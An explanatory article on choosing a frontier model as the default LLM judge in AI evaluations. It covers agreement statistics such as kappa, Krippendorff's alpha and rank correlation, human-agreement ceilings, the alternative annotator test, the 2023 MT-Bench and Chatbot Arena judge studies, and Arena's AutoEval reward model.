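# Choosing one frontier model as the default LLM judge: agreement with human raters, lenient weaker judges, and how to report the choice

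## What an LLM judge does and why evaluators settle on one

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that an evaluator prompts to grade or compare the answers of other AI systems. Evaluators use LLM judges when a test asks for essays, advice, reports or working software, where no answer key can list every acceptable response. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an influential precedent for the practice, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another. Many evaluations use a single model, the default judge, for all their official scores. Evaluators often choose a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time, because they believe its scores come closest to human judgment.

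### Why a script cannot mark open-ended answers

A script can mark a multiple-choice test or a sum by extracting the final answer and comparing it with the key. In *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, automatic marks matched those of experts on more than 95% of closed questions but on only 88.5% of open-ended ones, where two explanations can mean the same thing in different words. Differences in wording are also a problem for older text metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text. They score a correct answer in new words lower than a wrong answer that copies most of the reference. Most open-ended chat questions have no reference text at all.

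Even software, which can be tested automatically, is hard to grade with tests alone. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 engineering tasks with deliberately vague requests such as "Make this faster", does not score by hidden tests because one test suite cannot fit every valid solution. Tests also miss failures that an experienced engineer would catch at once, such as a password manager that has every requested feature but shows the saved passwords in plain text.

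People can check for such things, but they are slow. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts in the relevant occupation took over an hour on average for each comparison. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, while an LLM judge graded one for about $66. Some tasks also have few competent graders. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) needed native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic who could recognise an invented proverb. People must also grade again for every new system, because their grades apply only to the answers they read.

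### One request in three formats

Suppose a user asks why the Moon looks bigger near the horizon. Answer A reads: "It is an illusion. A photograph shows the Moon at the same size there as overhead." Answer B reads: "Great question! Near the horizon you look through much more air, which bends the light like a magnifying glass and makes the Moon bigger." Answer B is friendlier and offers a mechanism, but it is wrong because the atmosphere slightly flattens the Moon's image rather than enlarging it.

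In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains instructions, the request and both answers, with labels marking where each answer starts and ends. Zheng and colleagues instruct the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The judge writes a short explanation, then a verdict of A, B or a tie in a fixed format that a script can extract. For the Moon question, the judge might choose A for its accuracy or B for its detail.

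LLM judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, often the first. Evaluators therefore use order swapping, in which they run each comparison twice with the answers in opposite order and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

Single-answer grading puts only one answer in the prompt, along with a scale such as 1 to 10. The judge returns an explanation and a number, and the evaluator averages the numbers over all requests. Answer A might receive a 6 for being curt, and answer B an 8, or a 3 if the judge detects its error. This format needs far fewer judge calls when there are many systems. Comparing every pair of the 19 models on the sudo L7 leaderboard would take 171 calls per request, or 342 with order swapping, while single-answer grading would take 19. But two answers of slightly different quality can easily get the same number. Zheng and colleagues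 also expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when an evaluator replaces the judge model.

For rubric grading, someone who knows the subject writes a list of criteria, and the judge decides on each one separately. A rubric for the Moon question could give two points for stating that the Moon's image is no larger at the horizon, give one point for attributing the effect to perception, and deduct two points for claiming that the atmosphere magnifies the Moon. Answer A earns three points and answer B gets minus two. Abdoli and colleagues use such penalties. They also require each criterion to contain the fact it tests, which lets the judge check an answer without already knowing the fact. For example, a criterion must read "names Ottawa as the capital of Canada" rather than "names the capital of Canada."

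Evaluators use very different rules to turn verdicts into a score. Starace and colleagues arrange weighted criteria in a tree and average the scores up the tree to get a percentage. Heiner and colleagues fail an attempt that misses any criterion at the two highest severity levels, and they hide the severities from the judge. Evaluators also differ on whether to send criteria one at a time or all together, but this choice may matter little. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), sending the whole rubric at once changed the accuracy of three judges on one set of answers by between −0.9 and +2.2 points.

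The choice between comparing answers and scoring them against a rubric matters more. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how to grade open-text legal answers, describes a study in which attorneys recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly when they compared pairs of answers, but barely at all when they used a rubric. A GPT-5.4 grader also matched the attorneys' orderings better when it compared pairs. However, legal examiners must give candidates reasons, which a preference alone does not provide.

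In any of these formats, the evaluator can add a reference answer, a solution known to be correct, so that the judge checks the response against it instead of solving the problem. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) removed the detailed criteria from the judges' prompts, then the official answers as well. Removing the answers raised the judges' scores by 0.074 of full marks and made the judges agree with one another much less.

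### The case for a single default judge

A score from an LLM judge depends on the judge as well as on the answer. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models graded the same submissions and their grades differed considerably, whereas three gradings of one submission by the same model lay 6 percentage points apart on average. Even judges with nearly equal accuracy can err in opposite directions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models marked answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, and every combination of model and prompt was right at least 92.7% of the time. Yet on questions where the judges almost all agreed, some models erred only by passing wrong answers and others only by failing right ones. If a judge of the first kind grades system X and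 a judge of the second kind grades system Y, part of the gap between their scores comes from the judges. Using a single judge applies the same bias to both systems, unless the bias depends on who wrote the answer, as it does when a judge favours its own answers (self-preference).

Using the same judge also makes scores comparable across evaluations. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses GPT-4.1 to check answers against criteria from physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical information in Google's AI Overviews, kept that model, its prompt and its settings unchanged. On the benchmark's own validation data, the grader scored 0.707, compared with the 0.709 that HealthBench's creators had reported. *MeditronFO* (2026) used a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, which was more lenient on some of the criteria, so the paper did not compare its scores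 with published HealthBench results. By October 2026, however, GPT-4.1 was far from the frontier, so an evaluator could not get both comparability with those results and the most capable judge from one model.

Cost is another reason to use one judge instead of several. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) had eleven models grade the conversations in a test of visual question answering, producing 1.74 million verdicts on 187,200 conversations. One judge would have needed only one verdict per conversation. But a single judge saves money only if each panel member costs about as much as it does, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite earlier work in which a panel of small models cost substantially less than one large model.

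Cost can also be a reason not to choose the most capable model. Starace and colleagues tested several judges against human labels and chose OpenAI's o3-mini, which had an F1 score of 0.83. (F1 accounts for both wrongly passed and wrongly failed criteria, and the best possible score is 1.) The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, compared with $66 for o3-mini. In November 2026, Heiner and colleagues made GPT-6 Sol their default judge because they found it on par with frontier graders at a much lower price.

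These reasons for having a default judge don't require it to be the best one, since a mediocre judge can also be consistent, familiar and cheap. Evaluators choose a frontier model because they believe the most capable model is also the closest to human raters, and they often don't test that belief. Vaugrante and Hagendorff observe that researchers typically pick the judge model by intuition. They cite a 2026 analysis of papers on text generation, which found that fewer than 8% of the studies using an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

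### What "closest to human raters" has to mean

The belief combines three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

One claim is that the judge agrees with people. To support it, an evaluator needs human labels on a sample of answers to the task at hand and a measure of how often people agree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the automated grader they trained agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. That puts the grader close to the human rate, but 66% would be far below it if experts agreed 95% of the time. Their paper offers the grader as a cheaper proxy and still recommends grading by human experts.

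Evaluators may also claim that their judge agrees with people better than other models do. An agreement figure for a single judge can't show this, because an untested model might have done better. The evaluator has to run at least two judges on the same answers and compare both with the same human labels. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, did this with a DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 5, which both judged 3,000 responses. One of the authors labelled only 504 of these, without seeing the judges' verdicts: all 252 on which the judges disagreed and another 252 on which they agreed. This focuses the human labelling on disagreements, where the choice of judge matters. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%. A gap of 1.4 points based on one person's labels is weak evidence for ranking the judges, and the authors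 also gave a different reason for choosing DeepSeek, which was that it was less likely to credit borderline answers.

The remaining claim is that the judge stays reliable on new systems. Validation uses answers from the models available at the time, but later models may make subtler mistakes or write in a style absent from the sample. Checking whether the earlier result still holds requires new labels. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) validated its judge again when it added five newer models. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 later replaced Sonnet 5 partway through the study, it checked the judge against author labels on 21 more responses from the new model. That is a small sample, but without any such check, the evidence for a default judge used for years would come from systems that few people still use.

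All three claims also leave open what the human labels measure. Evaluators call labels a "gold standard" whether they record preference, such as which answer a user liked better, or correctness, such as whether an expert finds the answer true. In the Moon example, a user who does not know the explanation could sincerely vote for answer B, while a physics teacher would mark it wrong. A judge that picks answer A would then agree with the teacher but not with the user.

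*DSArena* (2026) collected users' votes on the work of data-science agents and had LLM judges decide 500 of the same comparisons. Users gave more weight to visual clarity and presentation, while the judges gave more weight to statistical justification. An evaluator who wants to predict which reports users will like would count that difference as judge error. One who wants sound statistics might trust the judges more than the votes, though the disagreement alone doesn't show that the judges got the statistics right.

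A judge can also misgrade answers to a problem it can solve. Zheng and colleagues show a logic puzzle in which oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and two answers both wrongly say that bananas do not cost the most. GPT-4 called both answers accurate and chose the one it described as clearer, although it solved the puzzle correctly when asked on its own. Preferring one wrong answer to another is defensible, but GPT-4 failed to catch that both were wrong.

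Many human labels mix correctness with other qualities. The experts in GDPval considered style, format and relevance along with correctness, and their ranking combines all of these. Some correctness labels also depend on LLM judges. When at least 90% of their judge designs agreed on an exam answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the majority verdict as the true label, which they acknowledge weakens their findings on accuracy.

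An evaluator who wants to justify a frontier model as the default judge has to say what its scores should track. They also need evidence that, on the task at hand, the model comes closer to that target than cheaper models available at the same time, and that it still does when judging systems released after the last check.

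## How agreement between a judge and human raters is measured

An evaluator can use several statistics to compare a judge's verdicts with those of human raters on the same answers. The choice matters because a judge can agree with the raters on 90% of answers and still miss every bad one.

### Percent agreement and agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Suppose human raters call 180 of 200 answers good and 20 bad. A judge that passes everything agrees with them on 180 answers, or 90%. A judge that passes 170 of the good answers and fails 10 of the bad ones also agrees with them on 90%, even though it catches half of the bad answers and the first judge catches none.

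Cohen's kappa distinguishes these judges. It measures how far their agreement with the humans goes beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each gave verdicts at their usual rates without reading the answers. It equals the human rate for each verdict times the judge's rate, added up over all verdicts. The humans say "good" 90% of the time and the judge that passes everything says it 100% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, and kappa is 0. The selective judge says "good" 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

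Two relatives of kappa differ mainly in how they treat chance. Scott's pi has the same formula, but chance agreement comes from the average of the two raters' rates. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With alpha, an evaluator can include any number of raters, leave gaps where a rater skipped an item, and count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa also counts near misses as smaller disagreements, but it works for only two raters.

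| Statistic | Judge that passes everything | Selective judge |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |
| Scott's pi | −0.05 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.45 |

No value of kappa is good enough for every purpose. Many papers use a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect", but they gave no evidence for these cut-offs. Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad answers. If the selective judge kept the same error rates on a test with 198 good answers and 2 bad ones, its percent agreement would rise to 94% but its kappa would fall to 0.13. Artstein and Poesio write in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that coefficients that weight disagreements by size are even harder to interpret than kappa, though they think such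 coefficients may suit many labelling tasks better.

### Rank correlation

Sometimes an evaluator only needs the judge to put answers in the right order. Rank correlation measures this and ignores the scores themselves. For Spearman's rho, the evaluator ranks the n answers by human score and by judge score, then takes the difference d between the two ranks of each answer:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

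Kendall's tau, which evaluators also use to compare leaderboards, counts pairs of answers. C is the number of pairs that the judge and the humans put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Both formulas assume no ties. If a judge ranks four answers as the humans do but swaps the middle two, rho is 0.8 and tau is 0.67.

A high rank correlation doesn't mean that the scores match. Suppose the humans give four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Rho and tau are both 1, but the judge never gives the same score as the humans, and kappa is −0.23. This judge would choose the same best answer as the humans, but with a pass mark of 4, it would pass two answers where the humans pass one.

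### The human ceiling

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being better than a careful human, although evaluators often treat the human-human agreement rate as a ceiling. Suppose 75% of voters prefer answer A to answer B. Two random voters agree if both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. A judge that always picks A agrees with 75% of voters, which is 12.5 percentage points above the human-human rate. This is the largest possible gap with two options and no ties. The gap falls to zero as the vote approaches an even split or unanimity.

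The judge in this example only has to pick the popular answer. A person predicting the popular choice could do just as well, but the random voters were only stating their own preferences. If most voters fell for a wrong answer, as they might in the Moon example, a judge would have to prefer it too to score well. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proved a general version of this for their own measure, which compares a judge with individual human annotators. They showed that a judge that always gives the annotators' majority label gets a perfect score.

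The comparison becomes more lopsided when the evaluator pools several votes into one label. The majority of three random voters picks A 84% of the time, so the judge that always picks A now scores 84%. A fourth voter would agree with the majority label 67% of the time. An evaluator who compares the judge's 84% with the 62.5% agreement between individual voters is scoring the judge against a less noisy label than the humans were scored against.

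### What pooled labels hide

Researchers in software engineering usually take the median or mean of the human ratings as the correct score and report one agreement figure for the whole test. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, November 2026) examines what such figures conceal. It reanalyses human ratings of 1,163 code summaries, 400 commit messages (the notes programmers attach to code changes) and 124 pieces of Java code, with three to nine raters per item.

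The items were grouped by how much the raters agreed. For example, six people scored each commit message from 0 to 4 on how well it explained why the programmer made the change. All six gave the same score on 21% of the messages, but on half of the messages the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. Alpha among the raters was 0.69 overall and 0.40 on this contested half.

A matched human baseline measures each rater's agreement with the median of the other raters. GPT-4, the best judge in the original study of commit messages, had an alpha of 0.75 with the pooled label. This was below the matched human baseline of 0.78, though above the 0.69 between individual humans. On the contested half, GPT-4 reached 0.63 and the matched baseline was 0.57, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4's lead there looked much larger against the agreement between individual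 humans, which was only 0.40.

Even a matched baseline can mislead on contested items. Items count as contested because the human raters disagreed on them, so selecting these items lowers the raters' measured agreement, while the judge's scores don't affect the selection. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat the matched baseline by 0.43 when rating how fully the summary covered the code. He et al. then put a human in the judge's place and selected contested items by the other two raters' disagreements. That human also appeared to beat the others, by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. Under the same conditions, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30, so its original lead is not evidence of superhuman judgment.

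The paper also tested three newer models that it calls frontier models, though OpenAI's GPT-6 models were already out by then. The table gives each judge's alpha with the pooled label, computed over all items. The original judge is GPT-4-turbo for code summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

| Task and criterion | Matched human baseline | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
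|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
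| Commit messages: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All 27 of the newer models' scores are significantly below the human baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the original judge in four of the nine rows, and the other two models each beat it in two. Human disagreement alone can't explain the shortfall, because the newer models also fell well short on summaries that all the raters had scored identically. The results cover only three tasks from one field, but they are evidence against the assumption that a more capable model is automatically closer to human raters.

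He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement for evaluators who need a single number. It compares the judge with individual ratings instead of a pooled label. A judge scores 0 if it agrees with the raters no better than random scoring would, and 1 if it agrees with them as well as they agree with one another. The measure gives more weight to items on which the raters agree, so the contested half of the commit messages carries only 17% of the weight for the "why" criterion. On that criterion, the open-weight model QwQ-32B scored 0.91, GPT-4 scored 0.87, and the three newer models scored between 0.75 and 0.80. A score above 1 would mean that a judge's ratings are closer to the human ratings than the human ratings are to one another, which a judge can achieve by predicting typical scores.

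### Judge's Verdict and human-like agreement

Another way to avoid pooled labels is to treat the judge as one more member of the human panel. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, October 2025) did this with 54 models. Three experts and the models scored the same 1,994 answers to questions about documents, giving each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched a reference answer.

A judge had to pass a correlation test before the authors considered its kappa. They used Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

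r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are the judge's score and the average human score for an answer, and x̄ and ȳ are their means over all answers. The 36 judges with an r of at least 0.80 went through to the next test. Like rank correlation, r is not lowered by constant harshness. In the paper's example, a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low has an r of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

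The remaining test compares the judge's average kappa with the individual experts to the kappas among the experts:

z = (judge's average kappa − mean human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if its z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. They found 23 human-like judges and 4 super-consistent ones, and these 27 form the top tier. The average kappa between two experts was 0.801, but the mean used to calculate z depends on which judge is on the panel. Qwen3-30B, with a kappa of 0.780, therefore has a z of −0.04, almost exactly the human average.

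The super-consistent judges agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. The paper says these judges may be more reliable than a single expert or may be ignoring subtleties on which experts reasonably disagree, and that its benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. A judge that predicts the majority opinion would produce the same pattern.

The tier's boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary. With a limit on z of 0.5 instead of 1, the top tier would have had 18 judges, and with a limit of 1.96 it would have had 33. Kappas within the tier ranged only from 0.753 to 0.813. Still, the ranking gives little reason to choose the newest or largest model. The four super-consistent judges were all open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 3 27B (0.812), while GPT-4o (0.728) and GPT-5's chat version (0.720) fell outside the tier. GPT-4.5 did well, at 0.806. All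 of these judges had a reference answer in the prompt, so the results may not carry over to open-ended chat, which has none.

### When a judge may stand in for a human

None of these statistics comes with a rule for deciding whether to use the judge instead of people. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to provide one. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
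2. The evaluator leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining people. For categories, closeness is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it depends on the distance from their scores.
3. The evaluator calculates the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
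4. A statistical test shows whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus a margin, ε. The margin reflects the time and money that the judge saves. The authors suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

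To compare several judges, the evaluator averages each judge's share from step 3 over all the annotators. This average, called the average advantage probability, is the chance that the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator.

A pass justifies using the judge in place of another annotator of the same kind, for the same task and items like those in the sample. It doesn't show that the judge is better than people, because the margin lets a judge pass even if it loses to experts somewhat more often than it wins. A pass on one criterion also doesn't extend to others. When models rated images of skin lesions, all of them passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape.

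Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. No model passed on MT-Bench, the chat comparisons from the 2023 paper that popularised GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4o came closest to the human experts, matching their majority label 68% of the time with an average advantage probability of 0.77, but it did not win against any of the three experts. Each expert rated only about 82 items and each item had two experts, so the models may have failed partly because the sample was small.

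A judge can also score well on the test by copying a lopsided distribution of scores, much as it can with percent agreement. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, Mistral 7B had the highest advantage probability of the six models even though its scores correlated only 0.12 with the human scores. The raters gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and Mistral was the only model that gave it nearly as often. The paper suggests reweighting the items when one label is this common.

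The alternative annotator test also requires the same people to label all the items, which rarely happens when large crowds contribute a few votes each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) drops this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one with the judge's. The judge passes if the evaluator can be 95% confident that the swap increases disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, by no more than 10%. With a standard prompt, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and with the best prompt for each combination they passed in 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, but GPT-5.6 Terra passed on only 8 of 17, no more than the small open-weight model Gemma 3 12B.

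One dataset had known correct labels, so the test itself could be checked against them. Eight of the nine model and prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average human passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A pass means little when the human raters barely agree, because replacing one human label with the judge's then makes little difference. The permitted loss also grows with human disagreement. In simulations, a judge that labelled at random began to pass once alpha among the humans fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs were below that threshold. Alpha was 0.12 for one set of generated images and 0.04 for generated videos.

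A judge can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed a test that drew labels from all the raters together. In separate tests for 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. No test of this kind can detect a mistake that the judge shares with the raters.

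## Single comparisons: judges against human votes

The belief that the strongest model judges most like a person rests largely on two sets of human votes that Zheng and colleagues analysed in 2023. Newer comparisons with human votes have found less agreement, and judges rank differently when they are tested on correctness instead of agreement with votes.

### The votes of 2023

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up. In one, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered all the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's first Claude model, and three much weaker models (Vicuna, Alpaca and LLaMA). The researchers recruited 58 people to compare the answers. Most were graduate students, whom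 the researchers counted as experts. Each person judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions, which gave about 3,000 votes in total.

Chatbot Arena was a public website where visitors asked two anonymous chatbots their own question, voted for the better answer and then saw the chatbots' names. An arena battle is one question with its two answers and the visitor's vote. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month, and Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 of them. Each battle had only one voter, so only MT-Bench shows how often people agreed with each other.

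The paper measures agreement in two ways. The first includes ties and treats a verdict as a tie if it changes when the order of the answers is swapped. Random verdicts would agree 33% of the time. The second includes only comparisons in which both sides picked a winner, so random verdicts would agree 50% of the time. The table shows both measures for MT-Bench.

| Who is compared | First answers, ties included | First answers, winners only | Follow-ups, ties included | Follow-ups, winners only |
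|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise comparison) and a human | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (single-answer grading) and a human | 60% | 85% | 59% | 84% |
| Two humans | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |

The well-known claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time comes from the "winners only" columns, which leave out 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a human on first answers. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with humans is three points above the human-human rate on first answers and one point below it on follow-ups. Zheng and colleagues interpret the 85% as a sign that GPT-4 sides with the majority, which is enough to beat the human-human rate. The votes are good evidence that GPT-4 agreed with a graduate student about as often as another graduate student did, but they don't show that it was a better judge.

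When people had voted against GPT-4's verdict, the researchers also showed them its explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included points that people had missed, or people may have given up a sound opinion because the explanation was fluent. We can't tell which happened without an independent check on which answer was better.

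### Why GPT-4 beat the other judges

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude as judges of arena battles. When judge and user both picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties included, GPT-4's lead grew to at least ten points.

The two counts differ because the judges reached usable verdicts at different rates. A separate experiment helps explain why. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. The last two columns of the table give the results.

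| Judge | Agreement with arena users, ties included | Agreement, winners only | Battles where judge and user both picked a winner | Same verdict after swapping similar answers | Favoured whichever answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 | 65.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 | 23.8% | 75.0% |

By a rough calculation, most of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 came from its greater consistency. GPT-4 picked the same winner as the user in about 1,690 battles (87% of 1,944), and GPT-3.5 did so in about 1,300. If GPT-3.5 had picked a winner as often as GPT-4 and still agreed with the user 83% of the time, it would have matched the user in about 1,610 battles. So about 310 of GPT-4's 390 extra matches came from picking a winner more often, and about 80 came from picking more accurately. For Claude, the same calculation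 shows that decisiveness explains an even larger share of the gap.

Some of the inconsistency had little to do with judging ability. Claude had been favouring the name "Assistant A", and when the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, it gave the same verdict in both orders 56.2% of the time, up from 23.8%. GPT-4's consistency barely changed. Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive, and the researchers did not use them in their main experiments.

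GPT-4 did have a large advantage in resisting padding. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

By 2026, evaluators no longer needed a frontier model to get consistent verdicts, though weak judges could still be inconsistent. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models, which choose between given options and return a probability for each without writing any text. On JudgeBench, a test of judges on hard questions, swapping the order of the answers changed between 7.7% and 12.9% of the strongest decision models' verdicts. It changed 38.6% of the verdicts from Kev-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop.

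### Why agreement depends on which systems compete

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose as the difference between the two chatbots' win rates grew, from about 70% for evenly matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most lopsided ones.

GPT-4 agrees with people more often on lopsided pairs because the popular answer is easier to predict. If people prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y in 95% of battles with a winner, always picking X gives 95% agreement. If they prefer each chatbot half the time, always picking X gives only 50%, and a judge has to compare the answers in each battle to do better. GPT-4's 70% agreement on close pairs is more impressive than its near-perfect agreement on lopsided ones because it shows that GPT-4 was responding to differences between individual answers.

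The 2023 study had many lopsided pairs. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-4 as a judge gave its own answers an average of 8.99 and LLaMA's 2.61. The overall agreement of 85% depends on the share of lopsided pairs. For example, a judge that agrees with people on 98% of lopsided pairs and 72% of close ones would score 85% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 72% on a test with only close pairs.

As the leading systems become more alike, agreement should therefore fall towards the lower end of the range. People should also agree with each other less, since they face the same close comparisons, so a lower figure does not by itself mean the judge has got worse. But an evaluator can't use the 85% from 2023 to estimate how well a judge will distinguish between two of today's strongest models.

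### Arena's model trained on votes

Chatbot Arena has since become a company called Arena. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, a way to rank a new model before enough people have voted on it. AutoEval uses a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Arena trained it on millions of votes to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. Arena reports that the reward model predicts human preferences 8 to 10% more accurately than the frontier LLM judges it was compared with, which were GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro.

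AutoEval scores a new model in four steps:

1. It samples real requests and answers from Arena's live battles.
2. The new model answers the same requests, and its answer replaces one of the two originals.
3. The reward model scores both answers, and AutoEval converts the scores into the probability that a person would prefer the new one: P = 1 / (1 + e^−(new score − old score)). If the new answer leads by one point, it gets 0.73 of a vote.
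4. Arena combines these fractional votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates the leaderboard score in the usual way.

Arena tested this with a reward model trained on data up to the end of April 2026. For models released later, AutoEval's ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. AutoEval put two models in the right order over 90% of the time when their true scores were more than 10 points apart, and it made no mistakes beyond 15 points. Live votes can't separate models within 5 points of each other. These results are for whole systems, where errors on single votes can average out, so they don't measure how often the reward model predicts an individual vote correctly.

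The claim of 8 to 10% is also hard to interpret because Arena's announcement does not give the underlying accuracies or specify whether the difference is relative or in percentage points. If the LLM judges were right 65% of the time, a 10% relative improvement would mean 71.5%, and a 10-point improvement would mean 75%. GPT-5 was almost a year old in July 2026, so the comparison doesn't cover the strongest judges available at that time.

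Still, the reward model plausibly has an advantage. Arena explains that many requests are difficult and both models are strong, so often neither answer is better in every respect. LLM judges then struggle to choose, which is consistent with the 2023 results for close pairs. The reward model has learned from millions of examples which qualities Arena's users tend to favour in such cases, and a judge does not gain that knowledge just by being more capable. This is a strong argument against using a frontier model as the default judge if the evaluator wants to predict these users' votes. It is much weaker if the evaluator wants to know which answer is correct, because the reward model also learns any mistakes that voters make regularly.

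A trained judge also needs updating. Arena reports that users' expectations shift and the differences between models become subtler, so it has to keep combining old votes with recent ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators often prefer trained judges to prompted frontier models because they perform better despite being smaller and are less prone to common biases. They study how well these judges perform as the models they grade change.

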